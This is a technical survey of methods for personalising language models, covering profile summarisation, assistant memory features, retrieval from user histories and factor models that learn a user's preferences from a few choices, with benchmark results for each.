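A general-purpose model asked to summarise a user won't necessarily include the facts that best predict the user's choices. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the model to include them, using a method called PLUS. A summariser writes a profile from the user's past conversations, and a reward model uses the profile to score two new answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the summariser according to how well its profile helps the reward model predict which answer the user chose. The reward model learns from the same choices, and training alternates between the two models. An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), also rewarded summaries for their predictive value but kept the predicting model fixed.

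In a deliberately simple test of this training, half of the simulated users preferred statements about cats and half preferred statements about dogs. For one of them, the untrained summariser wrote, "The user prefers short, factual information and tends to reject detailed anecdotes." This described an accidental feature of the chosen statements and left out the animal, which the summariser named after training. The trained summariser also worked for new users who cared about birds or rabbits. For these users, the reward model was 94% accurate when given the summaries, compared with 73% when given the past choices directly.

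In a harder test, simulated users cared about either helpfulness or honesty. Accuracy was 58% for a pooled model, 60% with untrained summaries and 69% with trained ones. The trained summaries matched the accuracy of a reward model that was told the true preference. Using GPT-4o as the summariser gave 59%, so training mattered more than the summariser's general ability.

Results for real people were weaker. Nam, Wan and colleagues trained PLUS on 1,000 PRISM participants:

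| Accuracy on PRISM | Pooled reward model | PLUS |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations of seen users | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Unseen users | 62.9% | 59.7% |

PLUS did better for people in its training data but worse for the 308 new users, who matter more in a deployed product. Nam, Wan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data for such varied preferences. The profiles of new users were often vague; one described a preference for "a balanced response between detail and brevity".

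They also report that GPT-4o's answers to unseen users won 72% of comparisons against its ordinary answers when it had the PLUS profile. The judge, however, was a reward model that relied on what users had said they valued. On unseen users' real choices, that kind of model was right 62.3% of the time, slightly less than the pooled model. The 72% therefore shows that profiles changed the answers in the direction of people's stated values, but not that people would have liked them better. (Profile prompts also did poorly with real people in *PRISM-X*.)

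A later method, *POPI* (2025), trains the model that writes the answers as well, so that it learns to use the profiles it receives.

### The notes that ChatGPT and Claude keep

Commercial assistants already keep written notes on their users. ChatGPT has had two systems for this. The older one keeps a list of separate "saved memories", some of which the user has asked for. The newer one, introduced in June 2026, uses a background process called "dreaming" to combine information from many conversations without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the newer system can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

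Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, type corrections, or mark an item "Don't mention this again". They may also see which chat or file contributed to an answer. The summary is high-level and may omit details that ChatGPT still uses. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

Claude's memory became available to all users in March 2026. Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* describes how, at that time, Claude extracted details such as a person's role and preferred format after each chat and added them to a running summary. Claude now saves topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can also tell it to remember something. Anthropic gives each project a separate memory, so preferences from one kind of work are less likely to affect another. By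 default, Claude doesn't save certain sensitive topics, and The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that it never keeps some others, including criminal history and immigration status.

There is some evidence that these systems are improving. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, in which ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3% between 2025 and 2026, and its recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. But OpenAI's example of a preference is a user saying they are vegetarian, and following a stated preference is much easier than inferring an unstated one from choices and edits. When Ryan and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's older memory by having a 70-billion-parameter model write one to five insights after each interaction, the notes made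 no clear difference to its predictions of users' choices.

### Does a summary lose too much?

The SynthesizeMe results support Liu and colleagues' objection that profiles lose detail, since past choices helped where the persona didn't. In the PROSE experiments, putting the user's writing samples directly in the prompt covered 84% of the distance to the true preferences, compared with 73% for the profile. Samples worked best for overall form, such as writing in the style of a tweet, which the profile tended to break into fragments like "use emojis for emphasis". The profile was better at tone, such as being sharply critical.

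Combining the profile with samples worked best, at 88%, and in a small test with 16 people the combination beat samples alone in 69% of comparisons. The profile's main advantage over samples is that it needed only about a tenth as many prompt tokens. With GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, it also did slightly better than samples.

The best evidence that a short profile can replace a long history comes from *PERSONAMEM-V2* (2025), in which Jiang, Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate conversations for 1,000 fictional users who reveal their preferences in passing. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions what they like to eat. Each history ends with a request and four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user.

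Jiang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to read a 32,000-token history in eight pieces. After each piece, it rewrote a memory of at most 2,048 tokens, before seeing the user's question. It then answered from the memory alone, and the training rewarded every rewrite that led to a good answer. This model got 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions right and 60.7% of the open-ended ones. The same model trained to read the full history scored 53.8% and 56.0%, and GPT-5-Chat, which also read the full history but had no such training, scored 45.6% and 46.2%.

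Compression therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the model learns what to keep. However, the model learned this from 18,000 questions of the same kind as the test, each with a known correct preference, and no company has such labels for its real users.

### Stereotypes and other people's preferences

A model that writes a profile from little evidence has to guess the rest, and it can base those guesses on assumptions about what people of a certain age, job or nationality usually like. *PERSONAMEM-V2* measured this with six OpenAI models from 2025. The models read the conversations rather than a profile, but they had to make the same inference as a profile writer.

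| Type of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype of the user's background | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| Belongs to someone else | 17.5% |

Every history contained evidence of the user's actual preference, so a perfect reader would have done equally well on all of the first three rows. Relying on typical tastes would be reasonable if there were no such evidence. Profiles were least useful to the people they are meant to help most, those whose tastes differ from what others would expect. However, GPT-5 decided which preferences were stereotypical by guessing the user's background from the preference, so the categories reflect the associations of one of the model families under test.

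The last row covers cases such as a user pasting in a friend's message for translation. If the friend writes that she loves sushi, the model should not conclude that the user does. Accuracy in these cases was 17.5%, compared with 42.1% for users' own preferences. Guessing would achieve 25% on multiple-choice questions, although the margin of error on the 17.5% is almost 12 points. Mistaking a friend's preference for the user's does more damage in a profile than in a single answer, because the system reads "loves sushi" again before every later request.

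Training may reduce these errors, but Jiang and colleagues' breakdown covers only the OpenAI models, so it doesn't show whether the memory they trained relied less on stereotypes. A simpler precaution is to leave demographic details out of the prompt unless the user's request makes them relevant. Ryan and colleagues found that such details did not improve the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PRISM (53.9% with them and 54.4% without), although they did help the smallest model.

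The remaining safeguard is the user, who can correct the profile herself. This works well for simple facts, such as whether she likes sushi. It works less well for a line such as "prefers short answers in bullet points", which she might accept because it was true of her emails, much as annotators accepted choices that researchers had swapped. She would also have to open the memory page, and most users rarely even click thumbs up or down.

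## Keeping the history and retrieving from it

A system that keeps only a profile can't check a doubtful line against the evidence behind it. With retrieval, the system keeps the whole record, including the user's choice about train times, her edited email and her comment on inflation, and chooses evidence from it for each request. An edited work email can then shape the next work email without shortening an answer about pensions. Ryan and colleagues got gains from using past choices, and CIPHER got gains from looking up preferences by document. Both results support this approach.

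### How the search works

Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, helped to establish the usual procedure. LaMP is a benchmark of seven tasks, three of classification and four of writing, in which each user comes with a set of past items. The tasks include predicting product ratings, writing headlines and, as *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) describes it, paraphrasing tweets in the user's own style. The procedure has three steps:

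1. Split the record into items, such as single messages or rated answers, and index them.
2. Score every item for its similarity to the new request.
3. Put the few highest-scoring items in the prompt, followed by the request.

Two common ways to score similarity are BM25 and comparing embeddings. BM25, a formula from traditional search engines, adds up points for each word that the request and the item share, with more points for rarer words. In a common version, a word found in 2 of 1,000 items counts almost nine times as much as a word found in 500. Each repetition of a word adds fewer points than the last, and long items lose points because they are more likely to contain any given word. Embeddings are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. Unlike BM25, an embedding search can match "flight" with "plane".

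Retrieval did well on LaMP. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained the search component and reports an average improvement of 15.3% over a model without personalisation, ranging from 1.0% to 33.8% across the tasks. But LaMP's tasks suit retrieval. A journalist who needs a new headline has a record full of headlines, so the most similar items are also good examples, while a chatbot user's record is rarely so uniform.

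### When the useful item is about something else

Suppose a user once complained that the assistant's draft emails were too long, and now asks what to see in Lisbon over a weekend. The complaint and the question share no important words, and their embeddings are far apart. The search returns old chats about flights and Portuguese food, none of which shows how long an answer she likes. The complaint might not apply to travel, but the model can't take it into account because the complaint isn't in the prompt.

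Sparse feedback makes this more likely. If a user's requests fall evenly into 20 topics and she has left six pieces of feedback, the chance that at least one concerns the topic of her next request is 1 − (19/20)^6, or 26%. With 100 pieces, it would be over 99%. So for most users, the only evidence of their taste is usually about a different topic from the current request.

Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *LUCid*, tested how badly retrieval by similarity can fail. They assembled 1,936 requests whose best answer depends on something the user revealed in another conversation. For example, a good workout routine depends on the user's age, which may have come up only in an unrelated chat. For each request, they picked the revealing conversations least similar to it and surrounded them with irrelevant ones on the same topic as the request. In histories of 200 conversations, an embedding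 search placed a revealing one in its top ten for 34% of requests. For the 895 hardest requests the figure was 0.8%, lower than the roughly 5% expected from picking ten conversations at random.

These figures show a worst case, because real histories aren't arranged to defeat a search engine. But a more sophisticated ranking step doesn't easily solve the problem. When Okite and colleagues gave language models 30 candidates that included the right conversation, GPT-5.4-mini ranked it in the top ten for 8% of the hardest requests. Instructions to look beyond surface similarity raised another model, Qwen-3.5-27B, from 13% to 35%, which is about what random selection would achieve.

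It is unclear how often real requests depend on information from other topics. *UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that act for simulated users with profiles based on real interaction records. In this test, 28% of turns need information from another topic, but that share reflects how the researchers built the test.

Ranking by similarity also ignores whether a preference is still current. A search for music recommendations may rank a user's messages about loving heavy metal last year above recent ones that show their taste has changed. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) instead proposes ranking items by a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another.

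### Long histories and indirect preferences

Even when the evidence is in the prompt, a model may not use it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark that pairs each preference with a request whose usual answer would violate it. For instance, a user says she doesn't like jazz and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, with each preference expressed in three ways. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation separate the preference from the request. Most of the models tested, which date from 2024, followed the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten turns.

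Retrieving the five most similar exchanges gave the best results for most models, but a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences sometimes worked as well. On restaurant requests after 103,000 tokens, the reminder raised OpenAI's o1-preview from 14% to 98% but left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2%. So o1-preview could find the preference but seldom applied it without the reminder.

PrefEval probably overstates how well retrieval works. Okite and colleagues found that in 98.7% of PrefEval's cases, the relevant conversation was more similar to the request than a randomly chosen irrelevant one was. In their own benchmark, this was true in 51% of cases overall and 22% of cases with the hardest requests.

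*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a later benchmark with 100 fictional users and 1,300 preferences. Some users state a preference outright, while others only hint at it in remarks spread over several conversations. The GPT-5 models followed preferences less well as the hints became less direct and the history grew longer. In histories of 142,000 tokens, scores also fell when more of the unrelated conversation came after the preference.

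A reminder helped GPT-5 about as much as retrieval did at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval was better at 247,000. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B it was already better at the shorter length. Models also did worse when they had to extend a preference to a new subject, such as from cruelty-free cosmetics to cleaning products, which is the kind of step that the Lisbon example requires. (Each result comes from a single run, with another language model as the judge.)

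### Memory in real dialogues

These benchmarks use invented users, who tend to reveal their preferences more neatly than real ones. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,500 real conversations with chatbots, each between 6 and 249 turns long. A language model extracted facts and preferences from the conversations, and human annotators checked the results. The benchmark measures four stages separately.

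| Stage | Best general-purpose model | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts and preferences (F1) | 67% | 38% |
| Updating them after a new dialogue (F1) | 78% | 62% |
| Finding the right one among 1,000 distractors | 95% | 53% |
| Following preferences in an answer | 75% | 18% |

F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model extracts. Extraction was hardest when users revealed something indirectly. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of directly stated items but 0.3% of indirect ones, though the gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-v3.2, which recovered 54% and 47%.

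The third row describes language models that read every candidate. The search methods that memory products typically use did far worse as the number of distractors grew, with embedding similarity falling to 49% and BM25 to 21%. The distractors were random, so this test, unlike LUCid, was not designed to be hard for similarity search.

Xiao and colleagues also added seven memory systems to GPT-4.1-mini. One, EverMemOS, raised the share of answers that correctly used known facts about the user from 41% to 72%, but the other six lowered it. All seven made the model worse at telling real information from role-play, where its accuracy was only 26% without them. For example, if a user once pretended to be a student in a story, a memory system may retrieve that as a fact about him when he asks for help with his CV. The researchers attribute such errors to the model relying too much on whatever the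 system retrieves. Other benchmarks measure this form of over-personalisation directly.

### Learning how to search each user's record

Most retrieval systems apply one rule to every user, such as "add the ten most similar items". *HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model read a user's history and write a small program for searching it. The program determines when to search, which search terms to use, how many items to fetch and which to discard. It also writes guidance for the answering model, for example on how to distinguish a stated preference from a weaker hint.

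Nobody knows in advance what the right program for a user looks like, so the method learns from results:

1. A shared generator, consisting of instructions and code, produces a program for each training user.
2. A fixed language model answers test requests with the help of these programs, and the benchmark scores the answers.
3. Another language model examines the programs, scores and errors and proposes a revised generator.
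4. If the revised generator's programs score higher on average, it replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats.

After training, the generator stays fixed and writes a new user's program from their history alone, without any scored answers from them. One test user had narrow tastes, including Spanish family comedies and dance, and his program looked up three records whenever a request involved ranking items. Another had varied interests, including music, Amharic practice and home repairs. Her program responded to cues such as the tag "#LatinMusic" by searching for her musical tastes and fetching five records.

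Tan and colleagues tested the method on assistant tasks (PersonaMemv3), choices between solutions (Mem-PAL) and shopping tasks that require transferring tastes between product categories (MemoryCD). The table gives scores with GPT-5.6-Luna as the answering model.

| What the answering model receives | PersonaMemv3 | Mem-PAL | MemoryCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 53.9 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| As much recent history as fits the budget | 55.8 | 28.7 | 37.8 |
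| Ten items found by BM25 | 56.0 | 27.9 | 36.7 |
| A running summary | 57.8 | 30.9 | 34.7 |
| Items and guidance from HyperHarness | 58.6 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

HyperHarness came first in seven of the nine combinations of benchmark and answering model, and second in the other two. Its lead over the best alternative was small with GPT-5.6-Luna but reached 6 points on PersonaMemv3 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Much of that improvement came from leaving out personal information when it didn't belong. The score for restraint rose from 66.9 to 77.7, while the score for applying preferences rose only from 49.9 to 51.4.

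The method also worked with shorter histories. With only the most recent 10% of records, it scored well above BM25 and long prompts with full histories on PersonaMemv3. Its score on MemoryCD rose slightly. Older records may have contained more noise than useful evidence. However, histories in these benchmarks can fill tens of thousands of tokens, so a tenth of one may still contain far more than six ratings.

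Irrelevant records did more harm than missing ones on Mem-PAL. The researchers replaced half of the text in users' histories with irrelevant catalogue text, and in a separate test deleted the same material. The score was 9.16 points lower after replacement than after deletion, a larger difference than the 5.7 points HyperHarness had gained over using no history in the main test with the same answering model. Irrelevant records probably did more harm because they can enter the prompt and mislead the model, whereas the model gives its ordinary answer when a record is missing. On the other two benchmarks, moderate noise mostly did little harm. Each robustness test used 12 users per benchmark and one random selection of the changes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

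This suggests that, in a deployed product, removing misleading items from a user's history may matter more than adding to it. Real histories contain such items because users paste in messages for friends, role-play and rate responses carelessly.

### Ignoring the irrelevant parts of a profile

Personal information can also worsen an assistant's search for outside sources. *Adaptive Personalized Conversational Information Retrieval* (Mo, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman looking for Egyptian souvenirs for her mother, who collects antique porcelain. Adding "antique porcelain" to the search may turn up antiques that aren't typical of Egypt. In the paper's experiments, merging the results of a personalised search with those of an ordinary one improved retrieval overall, but rewriting every query with the user's profile did not, and neither did using only the statements that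 human annotators had marked as relevant.

*RALI@iKAT 2026* (Hui, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains the search model to ignore irrelevant profile statements. The system turns the conversation and the whole profile into one embedding, without writing personal facts into the query, and compares that embedding with those of web passages. Training on 280 conversation turns, with human judgements of which passages were relevant, adjusts the embedding so that relevant passages score higher. In one case, a user with 13 profile statements asks whether a skincare method suits her. The statements about dry skin and skincare products strongly influence the embedding, while those about travel and work have little effect.

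This training raised the quality of the top three results from 29.0 to 33.1 on a 100-point scale, while queries rewritten by humans scored 36.3. The trained model scored 32.0 when given only the relevant statements, so it didn't need anyone to clean the profile first. But the test had only 44 turns, and better search didn't always produce better answers. In a trial with simulated users, the team's version with the lowest search score received the highest ratings for its responses. The same kind of training might improve searches of a user's own record, but it would need judgements of which past items helped with which requests.

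### When to put the whole history in the prompt

If a user has left only six ratings and two comments, the system doesn't need retrieval, because all of her feedback fits in the prompt. Ordinary messages take up more room but often still fit. The engineers whose logs Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied sent about 97 messages each in nine weeks. Assuming 200 tokens per message, that is about 20,000 tokens, far below the 142,000 at which GPT-5 did about as well with a reminder as with retrieval.

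Including the whole history is better when it is well within the length the model can use and the relevant evidence may concern a different topic from the current request. The HyperHarness experiments support this even for histories that had to be cut to fit, since the long prompt beat BM25 in seven of the nine combinations. However, the long prompt used 32,000 to 38,000 tokens per request, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for BM25. Retrieval makes more sense when the history is longer than the model can use, when requests closely resemble earlier ones, or when long prompts are too expensive.

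A model given a user's full history still has to work out what matters. On a 50-conversation version of LUCid, giving Gemini 3 Flash all the user's messages raised the share of suitable answers from 43% to 57%. Giving it only the one relevant conversation raised the share to 80%, and stating the relevant fact outright raised it to 96%. If the history contains no useful evidence, the system has to ask for more, predict the missing items or use what it knows about other people.

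## Placing each user among patterns learned from other users

A user who has left six ratings has probably given no evidence about the subject of her next request, but other people have rated answers on that subject, and some of them are likely to share her tastes. Recommender systems use similar tastes in this way when they suggest a film that was popular with people who liked the same three films as you. Several methods apply the idea to language models. They assume that tastes differ mainly along a few shared dimensions, so a system can learn those dimensions from everyone's feedback and describe each new user with a few numbers. The lasting differences between PRISM participants are at least compatible with this assumption.

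### Two types of user and three choices

Suppose earlier feedback has shown that users come in two equally common types. When offered a short and a long answer, type A users pick the short one with probability 0.8 and type B users with probability 0.3. A new user picks short, short and then long. A type A user would make these choices with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and a type B user with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is type A rises from 0.5 to 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.063), or 0.67. The probability that she picks the short answer next time is then 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or 0.64, up from 0.55 before she made any choices.

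The larger benefit is in predicting preferences she has never expressed. If type A users also prefer plain language to technical terms 90% of the time, and type B users 40% of the time, her three choices about length raise the predicted chance that she prefers plain language from 65% to 74%. Her own record contains nothing about technical terms, so the improvement comes entirely from other people's data and is only as good as the link between the two preferences in the real population.

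Assuming fixed types can also make a system confidently wrong. If a user picks short answers half the time, then after 25 short and 25 long choices, the same calculation gives a 99.9% probability that he belongs to type B, and the system predicts that he will pick the short answer 30% of the time. Most of the methods that follow avoid this by treating each user as a mixture of patterns.

### The factor model

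The usual way to write such a mixture is the factor model:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uk φ_k(x, y)

The function φ assigns k base scores to each answer y to a prompt x. These scores are the same for everyone, and each user u has their own weights w_u on them. One base score might be high for brief answers and another for warm ones. If a user has a weight of 1 on brevity and −0.5 on warmth, and answer A is one unit briefer and one unit warmer than answer B, then A's reward is 0.5 higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. Because φ also depends on the prompt, a single base score can represent a pattern such as "short emails but full explanations of pensions", if enough earlier users had that combination of tastes.

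A few comparisons can constrain all of a user's weights only if there are few weights. The reward model that Bose and colleagues build on represents each prompt and answer as 4,096 numbers, and a developer could in principle fit 4,096 weights to each user. But each comparison constrains the weights in only one direction, the difference between the two answers' representations, so ten comparisons cover at most ten directions. The weights could change in any of the other 4,086 or more directions without affecting how well the model fits the ten choices. With six base scores, and so six weights per user, ten comparisons can cover every direction.

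Ten comparisons still give only a rough estimate of a user's six weights. Even if the two answers in every comparison differ by one unit on all six base scores, the bound of 2/√n puts the standard error of each weight at 0.63 or more, which is too large to distinguish a weight of 0.5 from zero. Restricting the weights, for instance by penalising large ones, can reduce the error if most users' weights lie in the range that the restriction favours.

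### Learning the base scores

A language model has no fixed catalogue of answers, so LoRe, which Bose and colleagues developed, learns a function that works on any text. It learns a matrix that converts the 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model into a few base scores, along with a set of weights for each user in the training data. Each user's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. For a new user, LoRe keeps the matrix fixed and fits only the weights.

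In one test, 1,000 new simulated users supplied nine comparisons each. LoRe predicted 93.3% of their other choices correctly, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model. However, the researchers had created these users by taking weighted sums of the scores from ten existing reward models, so the factor model's assumption was true by construction. The result shows that LoRe can find the weights when they exist. (Bose and colleagues also report a gain for real people, on PRISM.)

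*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that needs many users to judge the same pairs of answers. Their choices form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce a table, supplies starting values for the weights and base scores, and further training improves them. Without these starting values, results varied much more between training runs, partly because many solutions fit equally well. For example, doubling every base score and halving every weight changes no prediction. PReF penalises large weights to limit the range of equivalent solutions.

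Few datasets contain such overlapping judgements. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the participants and supply 50 judgements for each pair. With 40 answers per simulated user, using more than six base scores improved accuracy only slightly. Six may be too few for real people, who may differ in more complex ways than GPT-4o's simulations of them. A reward model trained only on one user's choices needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy.

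PReF also chooses what to ask a new user. After each answer, it works out which weights are still plausible and looks for the pair of responses whose predicted score difference varies most across those weights. If the first few questions were mostly about length, the next pair might differ in formality. With 15 questions chosen this way, PReF did as well as with more than 40 chosen at random.

When GPT-4o simulated the PRISM participants, ten choices were enough for PReF to reach an 80% win rate over unpersonalised responses. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses, and PReF learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was a revision of it that PReF had selected from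 many stylistic variants to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

This average is encouraging for such a short questionnaire, but some volunteers almost always preferred the personalised answer while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base scores, which came from simulated users with traits such as formality and humour, may not have covered what the indifferent volunteers cared about. Volunteers also never compared the default answer with a revision chosen to suit average tastes, so the test can't show how much of the 67% came from knowing the individual and how much from revisions that most people would have liked.

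### Prototypes and hidden variables

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each person has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever answer lies closer to it. Political scientists and psychometricians have long used such models to describe differences in preference, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. PAL learns a small set of prototype points from everyone's comparisons and treats each user's ideal point as a weighted average of them. For a new user, the system starts from the average of earlier users and then adjusts only the new user's weights.

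An ideal point can describe someone who likes medium-length answers and dislikes both extremes. Yet the model is closer to the factor model than it looks. If f is an answer's position and z is the user's ideal point, the score is

−|f − z|² = 2z · f − |f|² − |z|²

The last term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels. The middle term is the same for every user, so the result is a factor model with user weights 2z plus a shared score. PAL also has a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this is a special case of the factor model.

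Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, doesn't fit any weights when a new user arrives. Instead, a network called an encoder reads several of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that stands for her tastes. The reward model then scores answers using a value of z drawn from this distribution. Training maximises

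E[log P(choices | z)] − KL(q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term is larger when z helps to predict the user's choices. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q has moved from the prior p, the distribution the system assumes before it sees any choices. Moving q away from the prior therefore improves the objective only if predictions improve enough to outweigh the divergence. This keeps q close to the prior when there is little evidence, just as three choices moved the probability of type A only to 0.67. To train the encoder, VPL needs several comparisons from each person in its training data.

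Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty and had answered a few questions from a fixed survey. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, VPL predicted 75% of choices and a pooled model predicted 50%. The researchers had removed pairs on which the two types of user agreed, which left the pooled model little to learn. To simulate inconsistent users, they also reversed some of the survey answers. VPL still beat the pooled model with a quarter of the answers reversed, and matched it with half reversed, when the answers carried no information.

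The encoder makes VPL quick to adapt, but it seems to gain little from longer records. Shenfeld and colleagues compared three methods on simulated users:

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

Bose and colleagues likewise found that extra examples hardly changed the representations that VPL and PAL gave to new users. Both comparisons come from teams with a competing method. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) later reported in *PerSPL* that LoRe was also more accurate for new simulated users (94.0%) than VPL (89.8%), a pooled model (89.0%) and PAL (85.2%). But VPL and PAL ran on much smaller language models than the others in that test, so their lower accuracy can't be attributed to the method alone.

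### Steering the language model with a user embedding

The methods so far personalise the reward model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, personalise the language model itself. Their framework is called P-RLHF, and its training objective, P-DPO, is the weighted sum of two DPO terms used in *PRISM-X*. If Δ_u and Δ_0 are DPO's score differences with the user's own embedding and with the generic one, and σ is the logistic function, the penalty for each comparison is

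−α log σ(Δ_u) − (1 − α) log σ(Δ_0)

With α at 1, training would use only the individual embeddings, and the model would have no tested way to answer new users. With α at 0, training would be ordinary DPO with an extra embedding that is the same for everyone. Values in between train the model to answer both known and new users.

The embeddings can share information in two ways. Li and colleagues describe one in which each user's embedding is the generic one plus a personal offset. The offset can contain many numbers. In *PRISM-X*, an embedding fills ten token positions, or about 41,000 numbers for the Llama model in that study. Kirk and colleagues therefore built each embedding as a weighted sum of shared vectors, so that training had to find only one weight per shared vector for each participant. The factor model also reduces how many numbers must be learned per user in this way, but here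 the method is applied to the language model's input.

P-RLHF needs comparisons labelled by user, but different users don't have to compare the same pairs. Its main drawback is that new users get no personalisation until the system trains on their feedback. Until then, they receive a generic embedding that reflects common preferences and probably suits the majority best. Li and colleagues prove that when two groups differ, a pooled model's prediction is further from the smaller group's true preference. If the majority makes up 90% of users, the error for the minority is nine times the error for the majority.

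### Features that a language model names

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) obtains the shared dimensions without using other people's choices. All users answer the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible responses. GPT-4o reads only the questions and their possible responses, and names 20 features on which the responses differ, such as how humorous they are. A small language model then rates every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. FaST only has to learn each user's 20 feature weights, and fitting them for eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor. Finally, it trains a language model for each user by repeatedly generating answers and reinforcing those that score best under that user's weights.

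On one of two datasets, FaST learned from 50 of a simulated user's answers and then picked the user's preferred response from four options 75% of the time. A reward model with all its parameters trained on the same answers reached 72%. FaST's accuracy held up with as few as 16 answers. A small language model with all the user's choices in its prompt reached only 30%, barely above chance, perhaps because replying with an option's number is an unnatural task for it.

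Since the features have names, a user could inspect them and switch some off. Her answers could also stay on her own device. But FaST has no information about which weights are common or which tastes go together, so it can't make the inference from length to plain language in the two-type example. GPT-4o not only named the features but also wrote the responses and made the choices for every simulated user, so the features may describe those users better than they would describe real people.

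### Users who don't fit the patterns

A mixture can only describe users who lie between its components. In the two-type example, no mixture of the types picks short answers more than 80% of the time, so it will always underestimate the preference of a user who picks them 95% of the time. LoRe and PAL have this limit because their weights are non-negative and add up to one. PReF and FaST don't have this restriction and can place a user further out along a shared dimension. None of these methods can represent a preference that the shared dimensions omit, such as one for British spelling when no base score responds to it.

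Placing one of FaST's simulated users further out produced actions that suited him better than those he had chosen. The user, Grog, is an aggressive half-orc barbarian from a fantasy role-playing game, and he had to choose among actions written by GPT-4o, most of which were too polite for him. A language-model judge gave his chosen actions 2.87 out of 5 for fitting his character, compared with an average of 3.46 for all ten characters. FaST inferred from these poor options which features he valued, and the new actions it generated for him scored 3.30.

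Accuracy for unseen users, the usual test of generalisation, is weak evidence of how a method handles such cases. Researchers typically divide one group of people at random or draw seen and unseen simulated users from the same distribution. The unseen users are therefore new people with tastes like those seen in training. A better test would leave out everyone with a particular taste during training and measure how well the method serves them.

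Falling back on a pooled model may not give unusual users a sensible compromise either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so DPO trained on the pooled choices ranks it first.

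### What a few choices per person can reveal

All these methods except FaST have to learn the shared patterns from people who each made few choices. A larger number of people doesn't always make up for this. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons, however many there are, can't in general reveal which answer has the highest average reward across types. Two labels from the same person are enough for an approximate correction, because they show how much people differ. (The aim in their paper is a single model for everyone, but a personalised system faces the same problem when it learns its patterns.)

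As with the pooled 60/40 data described earlier, one choice per person can't distinguish an even mix of types A and B from a population in which everyone picks short 55% of the time. With two choices per person, 36.5% of people in the mix pick short twice, compared with 30.3% in the uniform population.

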